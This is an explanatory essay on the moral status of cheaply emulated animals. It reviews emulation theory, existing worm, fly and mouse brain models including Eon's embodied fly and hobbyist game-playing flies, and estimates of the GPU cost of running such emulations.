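# The moral status of cheap emulated animals

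## What emulated animals are and why their cost raises a moral question

An emulated animal is a computer model that copies the workings of a particular animal's nervous system closely enough to behave as that animal does. Making the copy would be a task for neuroscience, but it also raises an ethical question, because a good enough copy of a dog might feel things as a dog does. Most animals have far smaller nervous systems than humans, so emulating them should take far less computing, and people could one day own a great many emulations.

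Suppose that a laboratory scans the brain of a family's dog after it dies and builds a working model from the scan. The dog lives in a simulated garden and knows the family's voices. Running the model costs money by the hour, so the owner saves its state and stops the program at eleven every night, then restarts it at seven. If the dog has any experience at all, it does not experience the hours in between.

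Pausing the dog overnight looks harmless, perhaps kinder than shutting a living dog in the kitchen. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, said that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it stops experience and identity irreversibly. A pause that short does neither. But the same controls let the owner leave the dog stopped for ten years. She can also start it twice from one saved state and have two dogs with a single past, or return it to yesterday's state each morning, so that it never remembers a walk for longer than a day. Sandberg said that such possibilities confuse "many ethical systems".

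The price matters because the expense of feeding, housing and treating a living dog limits how many dogs people keep and gives owners some reason to look after the ones they have. If running an emulated dog for an hour cost less than keeping a light on, an owner or a games company could afford to run thousands and delete them on a whim. Whether that would be a moral problem depends on what kind of thing an emulated dog is.

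### Emulation and imitation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, separated emulation from simulation by asking what a model copies. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the causes inside the system that produce those results. They also gave a formal version. Let a system have a state x, which changes from moment to moment under a rule f as inputs I arrive, and which yields outputs O through a second rule g:

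x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f when each state of one system is paired with exactly one state of the other, so matching the outputs through a clever choice of G is not enough.

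No brain is likely to pass that test. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between the model and the original can grow until they behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a weaker standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise the living brain tolerates. Under this standard, the emulated dog has to do something the living dog might well have done, but not exactly what it would have done.

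When someone treads on its paw, a dog in a video game yelps because a programmer wrote an instruction to play a yelp on contact. A robot pet such as Sony's Aibo adds motors and a shell to much the same kind of program. Both are scripted animals, which imitate an animal's behaviour without modelling its nervous system. A statistical model fitted to years of recordings of a real dog yelps because yelps tended to follow such events in the recordings. In an emulation of the dog, modelled nerve endings fire in the paw, the signal runs up a modelled spinal cord, and activity spreads through the modelled brain until it reaches the muscles of the throat. An onlooker might hear no difference. One would most likely appear in a situation the recordings don't cover, such as a house fire, because the emulation would still include the dog's own fear circuits, while the statistical model could only extrapolate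 from its recordings.

Having a body does not distinguish an emulated animal from a scripted one, since an emulation could control a robot and a scripted dog can exist only on a screen. In *The march of the robot dogs*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow used machines like Aibo to ask what such companions are worth and how much people should value their relationships with them. Those questions are largely about the owner, but an emulation also raises the question of whether the dog itself has moral status.

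In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the economist Robin Hanson compared brain emulation to running an old program on a new computer with an emulator. The emulator makes the new computer behave like the old one, so the original program can run on it even if the user doesn't know how the program works. The alternative is to watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one that behaves the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise supposed that a modeller needs to know the parts of a brain and the local rules by which they affect one another, but needs only a modest grasp of what the whole brain is doing. They added that someone might learn everything about the parts and their interactions and still not understand how these produce consciousness. So a laboratory could accurately emulate the family's dog without learning whether the emulation feels anything.

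How much biological detail an emulation must include is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal assumes what they called scale separation, meaning that somewhere between single atoms and the whole brain is a level below which the details don't affect what happens at larger scales. Computers have such a level, which is why an emulator can work with bits and ignore the electric currents that carry them. Turbulent water doesn't, and if brains are like turbulent water in this respect, emulation in the strict sense is infeasible. Most of the experts at the workshop behind the 2008 report guessed that a human emulation would need something between a network of individually firing neurons and a model that also tracks the chemicals inside them. On that estimate, an emulation would need more than a connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses.

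Sandberg and Bostrom also ranked degrees of success. An emulation of an individual animal should be recognisable to people who knew the original. A "mind emulation", which has the experiences the original brain would have had, ranks higher, but they chose not to examine it because of the difficulties surrounding consciousness. The family's emulated dog could pass every test they did examine, and it would still be unclear whether the dog feels pain when someone steps on its paw.

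### Four terms

It is unclear whether emulated animals are sentient, meaning that they can have experiences that feel good or bad to them. Sentience doesn't require language or reflection, so a dog in pain is sentient even if it never thinks about its pain.

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Hurting a dog that has moral status matters even if nobody else minds, unlike denting a car, which matters because its owner minds. Immanuel Kant denied that animals have moral status and held that a man who kicks a dog acts wrongly because he is cruel, but does not wrong the dog. Jeremy Bentham thought moral status depended on the capacity to suffer. Other philosophers base it on an animal's desires and goals. The case for caring about emulated animals usually follows Bentham, so it depends on whether they are sentient.

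Two beings can both have moral status and still count unequally. A being's moral weight is how much its welfare over a given period counts compared with another being's welfare over an equal period. Someone may believe that a fish's pain matters, but that an hour of it matters less than an hour of comparable pain in a dog.

Substrate is the physical material that carries out a mind's processes, which is living neurons in the original dog and silicon chips in the emulated one. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that a mind emulation presupposes multiple realizability, the view that different physical materials can produce the same mental state. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum has argued against relying on this view. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) reports his objection that consciousness might arise from the way neurons convert information back and forth between electrical and chemical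 form. If so, a model that left out this conversion could behave like a dog without feeling anything.

### Where the idea came from

In an undated essay on the website Edge, the roboticist Hans Moravec considered simulating whole animal nervous systems, including their hormones and changing connections. He thought this might become possible within decades, but expected other routes to intelligent machines to beat it, because fine-grained simulation would be expensive and it is usually easier to design a circuit that does something than to work out how an existing one does it. He also expected "ethical hurdles" as simulations approached human scale, but showed no evident concern about the animals simulated before then.

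The 2008 report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007 and aimed to identify the technologies emulation would require. The participants deliberately left ethics aside until the science was clearer. Sandberg returned to the ethics in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), shifting the question from human-scale minds to laboratory mice. He judged the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposed treating them by analogy with the originals, on the assumption that an emulation "could have the same mental processes" as its model (quoted in Gizmodo).

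*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016, revised and enlarged in 2018) describes the economics of a society of emulated humans, or "ems". Engineers scan a human brain, run the model on a fast computer, train it for a job and copy it as often as the job requires. Hanson guessed that this might become cheap within about a century. Because anyone with spare hardware can make another worker, competition drives nearly all wages down to within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting services. Most ems are temporary copies that end after a short task. They live mainly in virtual reality. They can afford to save an archive copy of themselves at least every five minutes of subjective time, meaning time as the em experiences it. The cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed.

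Hanson added that ems can rarely afford active, intelligent characters to populate their virtual worlds. His figures suggest that this is because a companion with a human-sized mind needs roughly as much hardware as an em, which costs between a quarter and the whole of a worker's wage in his economy. If the hardware needed scales with the number of neurons and synapses in the model, a mouse, with about a thousandth as many neurons as a human, would need about a thousandth of the hardware that its em owner needs. An em could then easily afford to keep a mouse as a pet.

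That extension of Hanson's reasoning has two weak points. First, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that an emulated brain also needs a realistic simulated body and perhaps a simulated world, and these need not shrink in proportion to the brain. The smallest animals may therefore cost more to emulate than their neuron counts suggest. Second, a scripted animal would probably be cheaper still, and someone who only wants birdsong in the garden has no reason to pay for a bird's brain. Demand for emulations would have to come from people who would not accept an imitation, such as a family that wants its own dog back. Laboratories might also want them. *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies of a talk by Sandberg, described a full emulation as the ideal laboratory animal.

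### The argument from low cost

Put together, the neuroscience, the economics and the ethics yield an argument in five steps:

1. Small brains are cheap to emulate.
2. Cheap emulations that their owners can pause and copy will be numerous.
3. Some of them will be sentient.
4. Sentient beings count morally whatever their substrate.
5. So the welfare of emulated animals could become a large moral matter.

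Whether small brains are cheap to emulate is an empirical question about neurons, scanners and chips. Low cost would make large numbers of emulations possible, but how many there are will also depend on what people want, what they will pay for, and what the law allows. The ability to pause emulations may even reduce the number running, because an owner who can pause an emulated dog without harming their friendship has less reason to keep it running.

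The claim that some emulations will be sentient is partly empirical and partly philosophical. Experiments can show how faithfully a model reproduces a dog's brain, but they cannot by themselves show that faithful reproduction is enough for feeling, because that depends on what consciousness is. Mandelbaum's objection concerns this philosophical question, not the ethical principle that substrate makes no moral difference. The principle says only that if two creatures feel the same pain, the material of their brains gives no reason to discount either. A person can accept it and still be convinced that silicon feels nothing. Anyone who already thinks that a living dog counts because it can suffer should find the principle easy to accept. Someone who thinks that animals matter only through their ties to humans, or that only living organisms have moral standing, will reject it.

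The moral importance of sentient emulations depends on how many there are, how much each one counts, and how its life goes. Their lives might go well. Hanson argued that most emulated people, or ems, would find it good to be an em, partly because productive people tend to be happier. Nobody has a similar commercial reason to keep an emulated mouse content. Ems could also bargain or change employers, whereas animals, as Chomanski notes, could not sign a contract with anyone who offered to protect them.

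A rough way to combine these quantities is to multiply them:

expected moral size = N × h × p × w × u

Here N is the number of instances (separately running emulations), h is the hours of subjective time each one lives, p is the probability that they are sentient, w is the moral weight of an hour of their welfare, and u is how good or bad an average hour is for them. In an invented example, there are 10,000 instances of the family's dog, with a 1% chance of being sentient and, if they are, a hundredth of a living dog's moral weight. Hour for hour, and with lives of similar quality, the 10,000 instances together count for as much in expectation as one living dog.

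Instances that start from the same stored state and run in the same way are presumably either all sentient or all not, so running ten thousand of them does not give ten thousand independent chances of sentience. On these figures, there is a 99 per cent chance that nothing is at stake for the emulated dogs and a 1 per cent chance that as much is at stake as in the lives of a hundred living dogs. The average is equivalent to one living dog, but people who agree on every number may still disagree about whether to treat this risk as they would treat one living dog.

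## How close existing worm, fly and mouse models come to emulation

The ten thousand dogs in that sum are hypothetical. Nobody has mapped every synapse in a dog's brain, let alone run a copy of it. The closest existing models are of a roundworm, a fruit fly and part of a mouse's brain. In March 2026 a company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. If it had, N in the formula might already be above zero, and how to treat emulated animals would be a practical question.

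Researchers have no agreed test for such claims. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) kept Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulation and emulation and tried to make it measurable. They graded a model's wiring on a scale from random connections to a complete and verified connectome, and its learning from none to changes that last for years. They reserved the term "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the animal's neurons. They found that no model scores highly on every scale. Two of the five authors, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov, also helped to build the fly and mouse models discussed below, so this finding comes partly from people who work on such models.

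Six tests cover most of what they ask of a model:

1. Coverage: does it include nearly all of the animal's neurons, connected as they are in the animal?
2. Activity: given the same input, do its neurons fire as recordings from the living animal show?
3. Behaviour: does it do what the animal does, including in situations that nobody used to build it?
4. Perturbation: if someone switches a neuron on or off, does the model change as the animal changes?
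5. Learning: does experience alter what it does later?
6. Body: does it sense and move a body, so that each movement changes what it senses next?

Perturbation is the best test for telling emulation from imitation, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. HHMI Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks and flies very realistically. Researchers recorded the movements of real flies, trained an artificial neural network to mimic them and used the network to control an anatomically accurate body. The simulation resembles a real fly closely in behaviour and body, but it has no copy of a fly's neurons, so researchers can't switch off a counterpart to the neuron that makes a real fly turn left.

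### A worm with a complete map

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm with 302 neurons. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, and researchers now have about ten, covering both sexes and five stages of development. If a connectome were enough, someone would probably have emulated this worm long ago. The best worm models connect a simulated nervous system to a simulated body in simulated surroundings. Zanichelli and colleagues say these models reproduce basic behaviours.

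A connectome leaves out much of what determines whether a neuron fires. If it shows that neuron A makes ten synapses onto neuron B, A might make B fire, inhibit it or have almost no effect, depending on which chemical A releases, how many receptors B has for it and how close B already is to firing. A modeller who doesn't know these details has to guess them or adjust them until the simulated worm crawls. Many different settings might make it crawl, and most of them would not match those in the real worm.

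Neurons also affect one another without synapses, for instance by releasing neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that drift to cells the neuron does not touch. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) cite experiments in which the worm's connectome poorly predicted how activity spreads from neuron to neuron, and they take this as evidence that such signals matter.

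Recordings could supply some of what the map lacks, but even the best capture only about half of the worm's neurons at once. Most rely on molecules that glow when a neuron is active, and these respond too slowly to follow fast signals. Recordings alone also can't show whether two neurons that are active together are driving each other or both following a third. Some researchers therefore propose stimulating neurons systematically across the whole nervous system and fitting models to the responses. Current worm models do well on coverage and have simple versions of behaviour and a body, but nobody can say with confidence that their neurons work as the worm's do.

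### A fly brain built from its wiring

A fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but the best-known model of its brain involved almost no adjusting. Shiu and colleagues started from FlyWire, a connectome of an adult female fly's brain, and modelled all 127,400 neurons that people had checked by then. They treated each one as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron. Incoming signals raise the neuron's voltage, which leaks away over time. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Every neuron had the same threshold and leak rate, whatever the shape or type of the real cell.

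The voltage v of each neuron and the input g acting on it follow two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T,  dg/dt = −g / τ

Here V is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. The neuron fires when v reaches −45 millivolts. Whenever an upstream neuron fires, g jumps, after a short delay, by

w = s × n × 0.275 millivolts

where n is the number of synapses between the two neurons and s is +1 if the upstream neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. The team took s from existing predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. The equations imply that a single spike would have to arrive through roughly 160 excitatory synapses to make a resting neuron fire. With fewer synapses, several spikes have to arrive close together.

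The constant 0.275 is the only number the team fitted. They stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second and set the constant so that MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's proboscis when it feeds, fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. Everything else came from the connectome, the chemical predictions or earlier work on flies.

MN9's response to sugar is not much of a prediction, because the team chose the constant to produce it. But some 50 million synapses share that constant, so choosing it could not have determined the path from the taste neurons to the muscle. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real connection strengths, but in 1 run out of 100 when the team shuffled them at random.

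The better evidence comes from switching neurons on and off. Biologists can breed flies in which light does this to a chosen type of neuron, so they can repeat in a living fly what they did to the model. The team did this with 106 cell types in the fly's feeding region. The model predicted that 11 of them would activate MN9, and 10 of those did make living flies lift the proboscis. So did 4 of the other 95. The model was right about 101 of the 106, but answering "no" every time would have been right about 92. The stronger result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do move the proboscis, with one false alarm.

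The model also predicted results that were not yet known. A group of taste neurons called Ir94e had seemed to attract flies to mild salt. In the model they suppressed feeding but, unlike bitter neurons, not strongly enough to overcome a very sweet taste. Both predictions held in living flies. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, one set of touch neurons barely excited a key grooming cell in either the model or the fly, although it connects directly to that cell through 78 synapses. Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% agreed with experiment. The figure was 84% without the screen of 106 cell types, which contained many easy negatives.

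Some of the errors clearly come from the model's simplifications. Switching on a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but not the model fly. Phantom appears to work by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which releases the cells that neuron was holding back. The model's neurons are all silent until stimulated, so there is nothing to release. The model also underestimated the role of a cell type called Usnea. When the team blocked, only in Usnea cells, a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides, the effect was the same as switching the cells off, and the model doesn't include neuropeptides.

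This result is strong evidence that wiring carries information about function, but the model is far from a complete emulation. It covers the brain but not the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings. It predicts well which neurons respond, but the team did not expect its firing rates to be accurate. It does not learn, and each run lasted one second. It also has no body, so MN9's firing does not produce any feeding movement.

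### Eon's fly in a simulated body

Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company in San Francisco, connected the model to a body. In its video a fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. The company said it had "uploaded" a fly, and used the phrase "a copy of a biological brain" (Tangermann 2026, *Researchers upload model of fly's brain to Matrix*).

A few days later, Eon Systems published a longer and more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Contact with virtual sugar or dust stimulates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The program computes the brain's response and reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body. Two of these neurons control steering, another controls forward speed, MN9 starts feeding, and others start grooming. The body moves, its new position changes what it senses,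 and the cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds.

Eon's simulated fly gets its leg movements from the walking controllers in NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. These controllers had learned to imitate real flies. The brain model steers them, which the company compared to predicting a car's course from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and they often act in groups. Eon used only a few, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one should affect the body.

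Vision has even less effect on what Eon's fly does, and Eon itself called the visual signals "decorative". The fly finds the food by taste. Eon did add a published model of part of the fly's visual system, and there is good evidence for that approach. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that a simulated optic lobe accurately predicts which neurons in living flies respond to different sights. A real fly flees when a dark shape looms over it. Looming signals activate escape neurons in the brain model, but Eon had not connected the escape response to the body.

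The company released code for the brain, which is based on the 2024 model. It had not released the new part of the work, the link between brain and body, when The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a hobbyist called chemicalmind spent about three days trying to replicate part of the work from the company's description and complained that nobody could verify the original.

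A rival experiment shows why the missing code matters. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a model of the *C. elegans* connectome to a simulated fly's body and used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements that made the fly walk. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of HHMI Janelia said that a random network might make Eon's fly walk too, and that without the details outsiders could not tell whether the fly connectome worked any better than a random network.

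That article says Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon describes links set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. On either account, realistic walking is weak evidence that the brain model is accurate. The fly also stops to groom and eats when it touches sugar, which is better evidence because the relevant signals pass through the modelled circuits. But Shiu and colleagues had already demonstrated those responses without a body. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that this was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

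### The fly that played Doom

Eon's fly had no nerve cord. On 3 September 2026, researchers at HHMI Janelia, Google and other institutions published a connectome of an adult male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that it contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, making it the largest connectome so far by number of neurons. Modellers can now trace connections from the eyes or antennae through the brain to the neurons that control the legs.

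Hobbyists had the modelled fly playing games within days. Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026) dates the first popular example to 5 September, when Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed a fly in Minecraft. Events in the game stimulate the modelled neurons, whose activity influences whether the fly flies, grooms itself or looks for food. Jessica Paquette linked the same connectome to Super Mario 64, where Mario jumped repeatedly into a wall. Another developer got a fly to park a car after hundreds of failed attempts. In Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), Arie Matsliah, a research scientist at Princeton, linked the craze to AI coding tools that can produce a simulation from a few prompts.

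Alex Wormuth, a software engineer in Tulsa, tried to get a simulated fly brain to learn while playing the shooting game Doom. Each frame of the game stimulates 3,335 brightness-sensing and 811 colour-sensing neurons in the model, and the program turns the resulting activity into movement and gunfire. When the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons. According to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, this alters the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, the part of the brain where real flies form conditioned reflexes. Wormuth cautioned that he had no evidence the model was learning to survive longer, and an earlier version had failed tests of conditioning. Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) reported that the character was still dying after thousands of rounds.

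In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. One simulated fly plays Beat Saber, a game of hitting blocks in time to music, but it was trained so heavily on one track that it could not play others, so it is unlikely to have been responding to what it saw. Other projects put a flexible, trainable program between the connectome and the controls. Such a program may learn the task whatever network it is connected to, a weakness that Brunton's worm-driven fly also exposed. Others trained the system through the connectome itself with backpropagation, the usual method for artificial neural networks. Mineault thought the connectome was irrelevant in both cases.

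Even an honest attempt would lack some of the data it needs. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how much current each one passes, how long the signal takes or how readily the receiving cell fires. Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies", though he thought the projects were fun and might lead to some real science. Getting an intact connectome to run the whole loop between brain and body is still a research problem.

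The videos made some viewers uneasy. Mineault mentions a Reddit user who suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly and building Roko's basilisk, an imagined future AI that punishes those who did not help to create it. The worry about torture probably applies best to the Doom fly, because its program uses the dopamine neurons to deliver a punishment signal whenever the character is hurt. Business Standard reports that Wormuth rewards kills instead, but in his own description, quoted by Infobae, the signal follows damage. Mineault answered that virtual fly brains are not conscious. His technical points show that the game flies are not emulations, so nobody can argue that they must suffer because a fly would. Whether such a program could feel anything is a separate question that depends on what experience requires.

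### A mouse cortex on a supercomputer

Mammals are much harder to emulate. In November 2025, teams led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki of Tokyo's University of Electro-Communications presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). It ran about 32 times slower than a living mouse's brain (Liarokapis, *Simulation of How Brain Works*, 2025).

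Each neuron in this model is a branching tree of many compartments, and the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* explains that the program tracks the flow of ions and the voltage within them. This detail, which is missing from the 2024 fly model, whose neurons have no shape, is a bigger advance than the number of neurons. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes an earlier mouse-scale cortex model, run on an IBM supercomputer, with 8 million neurons and 6,300 synapses per neuron, or about 50 billion synapses in total. Simulations have since grown far larger, and *CerebroSim* (2026) reports one at the scale of 100 trillion synapses.

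The simulation's weak point is its wiring. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, so a model with ten million has to get most of its connections from statistical rules and partial data. At best it resembles a typical mouse's cortex, without the memories or habits of any particular mouse. It also leaves out everything below the cortex. If a mouse has about 70 million neurons, as The Decoder reports, the simulation includes about a seventh of them, far short of 90%.

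The Allen Institute's images show the simulated cortex at rest, which doesn't test behaviour or learning. Arkhipov told GeekWire that running such a simulation doesn't make it a full or faithful copy of the brain. He presented the work as evidence that simulations this large are technically feasible, and said making them biologically realistic would take much more experimental data.

The fly models use a real animal's wiring but crude neurons, while the mouse model has detailed neurons but largely inferred wiring.

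### What the models leave out

The missing biology includes several things whose absence owners would notice at once in an emulated dog. One is plasticity, the capacity of connections to change with experience. In the 2024 fly model, connection strengths never change, so the thousandth taste of sugar has the same effect as the first. Eon lists learning among the things its own fly largely lacks. Wormuth's Doom fly has connections that change, but only in one small part of the brain, and so far it has shown no sign of learning. A dog built like this could not get used to a new house or remember that the vet had hurt it.

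Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine and serotonin, that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Shiu and colleagues had to model the neurons that release them as ordinary excitatory cells, although they expected this to be inaccurate. Better data will be slow to arrive, because living brains use hundreds of these signals and Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them.

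Neurons also differ in ways that a connectome doesn't record. The male fly's nervous system contains 11,691 types of neuron, according to Infobae. The 2024 model of the fly brain gave every neuron the same electrical properties. Electron microscopes, which produce nearly all detailed connectomes, reveal little about a cell's receptors or the channels that make it more or less excitable. In the fly data, they also missed gap junctions, where current passes directly from one neuron to the next.

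An emulation might be able to leave much of this out. Zanichelli and colleagues want to find out which details matter by collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worm, fish or fly, then checking what a model needs to match that animal. That work has begun in fish. Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary dataset that combines the brain activity and wiring of a single zebrafish larva.

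Eon acknowledges that its fly also largely lacks internal states such as hunger, tiredness and readiness to mate, all of which change how a living fly responds to the same drop of sugar. Hunger therefore does not prompt Eon's fly to eat, and a meal does not leave it full.

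## What it would cost to run an emulated animal, and when

Suppose modellers filled these gaps, and a program could get hungry, learn and tire as a particular fly does. Running it would probably still be cheap, because a fly's brain is tiny. A dog's brain has about 16,000 times as many neurons. The case for cheap emulated animals usually starts from counts like these:

| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Compared with a human |
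|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (entire nervous system) | 302 | 1 in 285 million |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | 1 in 860,000 |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 1 in 610,000 |
| Honeybee | just under 1 million | about 1 in 90,000 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 in 1,200 |
| Zebra finch | about 130 million | 1 in 660 |
| Cat | about 1.2 billion | 1 in 70 |
| Dog | about 2.2 billion | 1 in 40 |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 |

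*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies the report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), lists the figures for the worm, zebrafish, fly, mouse and human. A three-page digest of the same project, also titled *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), includes bees among the animals with fewer than a million neurons. The finch, cat and dog figures are rounded from counts in which neuroscientists dissolved brains into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted a sample. These counts used only a few animals, so the figures are reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

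Popular accounts often give much lower neuron counts for cats and dogs because they include only the cerebral cortex. An emulated dog would also need the rest of its brain, including the cerebellum, which holds most of a mammal's neurons. A few animals would cost more to emulate than a human. An elephant, for example, has an estimated 257 billion neurons, three times the human number.

### The cost formula

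To advance an emulation by a fraction of a second, a computer updates every neuron and every synapse. The work this takes is

operations per second = s × u × N × (a + k × b)

where N is the number of neurons, k the average number of synapses per neuron, and u the number of updates in each second of the animal's life. Each update takes a operations for a neuron and b for a synapse. The last term, s, is the emulation's speed relative to the living animal.

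The computer also has to keep the current state of every synapse in memory, which takes N × k × m bytes if each synapse needs m bytes. Emulations of any size would probably run on GPUs, the processors that also run most AI models. The number of GPUs, G, has to be large enough to do the arithmetic, hold the data and move it around, and whichever of these needs the most GPUs sets the price:

cost per hour of the animal's time = (G × p) / s + B

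Here p is the price of renting one GPU for an hour, including electricity, and B is the cost of simulating the animal's body and surroundings. When s = 1, the animal lives at its natural pace.

Most of the missing numbers appear in the appendices of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a LessWrong forum post about emulated humans. According to the post, the AI model Claude wrote most of these appendices, so the figures need checking against other estimates. The post puts the rent of an Nvidia H100, a common GPU, at $2 an hour. The chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and can do about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind a brain model needs, so a quintillion (10^18) operations cost about $8.

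The operation counts come from the data behind the 2025 report and are for a moderately detailed model, in which each neuron consists of five connected compartments. Each compartment follows the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the currents through a neuron's membrane. The model updates 10,000 times a second, and each update takes about 345 operations per neuron and 8 per synapse.

### Working it out for a fly

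A fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Simulating the neurons takes 0.48 trillion operations a second, and simulating the synapses takes 4 trillion. Together they use about 7% of one H100's computing capacity, which costs 13 cents an hour. At 8 bytes each, the synapses take up 0.4 gigabytes, a small fraction of the chip's memory.

The estimate of thirteen cents an hour is too low because it leaves out the time it takes to move data. A program that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second has to fetch those 0.4 gigabytes each time, which comes to 4 terabytes a second, and an H100 can move about 3. Running the fly therefore takes one and a third chips, which cost about $2.70 an hour in total, so moving the data costs twenty times as much as the arithmetic.

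Most of that traffic is wasted, since nothing happens at most synapses most of the time. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire about once a second, as the post assumes for cortex, each synapse needs roughly 100 operations a second instead of 80,000. Nearly all the remaining computation goes to updating neurons, and the cost of running the fly falls to between one and two cents an hour. Zanichelli and colleagues expect similar savings, but warn that software for event-driven models is still scarce and that the savings shrink in dense networks with high firing rates.

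They estimate that a fly's brain fits on a single modern GPU. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, says that a modern laptop can comfortably run insect-sized brains, though he assumes simpler neurons.

An older estimate is much higher. In *The case for emulating insect brains*, Collins (2018) first multiplied neurons by synapses by firing rate and got about a billion operations a second for a fly and ten billion for a honeybee. To allow for detailed neurons, he then multiplied by 1.2 million, which put a fly at 1.2 quadrillion operations a second and would require a supercomputer. But 1.2 million is the number of operations one detailed neuron needs per second, and his first figure was already a rate per second, so the product counts a full second of neuron computation for every spike that reaches every synapse. Multiplying 1.2 million by the number of neurons instead gives about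 0.16 trillion operations a second for a fly, which is close to the neuron figure above.

### Working it out for a mouse

A mouse brain is 420 to 460 cubic millimetres in volume. At about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre, it contains 210 to 230 billion synapses, or roughly 3,000 per neuron. This density is consistent with the one cubic millimetre of visual cortex that researchers have mapped in detail, but other regions may well differ.

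Emulating a mouse's 220 billion synapses with constant updating would take 18 quadrillion operations a second. About 270 H100s could do that arithmetic for $540 an hour, but moving the data would take nearly 6,000, at almost $12,000 an hour. An event-driven program needs only about four H100s for the arithmetic, but it needs 22 to hold the 1.8 terabytes of synapse state. Running the mouse this way would cost about $44 an hour, mostly for memory.

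Schons likewise says in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a mouse would need about 20 GPUs, even with the simplest possible neurons. The website of the 2025 report gives 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which agrees with the calculation above, and 5 to 10 quadrillion operations a second, which is about half the calculated rate or less. The two rates would match if a mouse had 60 to 120 billion synapses. However, a figure caption in the full report gives only 0.1 quadrillion operations a second. That total assumes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second per neuron, about what the neurons need by themselves, so it probably leaves out the synapses.

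The post estimates that emulating a human would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, with a central estimate of $40,000. Dividing $40,000 by 1,200, the ratio of human to mouse neurons, gives $33 an hour for a mouse, not far from the $44 calculated from the mouse's synapses.

### Where neuron counts mislead

The agreement between mouse and human is partly luck, because the cost depends mainly on synapses, and animals differ in how many they have per neuron. The worm has about 20, the fly 360, the mouse 3,000 and a human, on the post's figures, about 2,000. A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly but more than 4,000 times as many synapses. Hala Point, which Intel built from brain-inspired chips in 2024, has room for 1.15 billion neurons, about as many as a cat has, but only 128 billion synapses, fewer than a mouse has.

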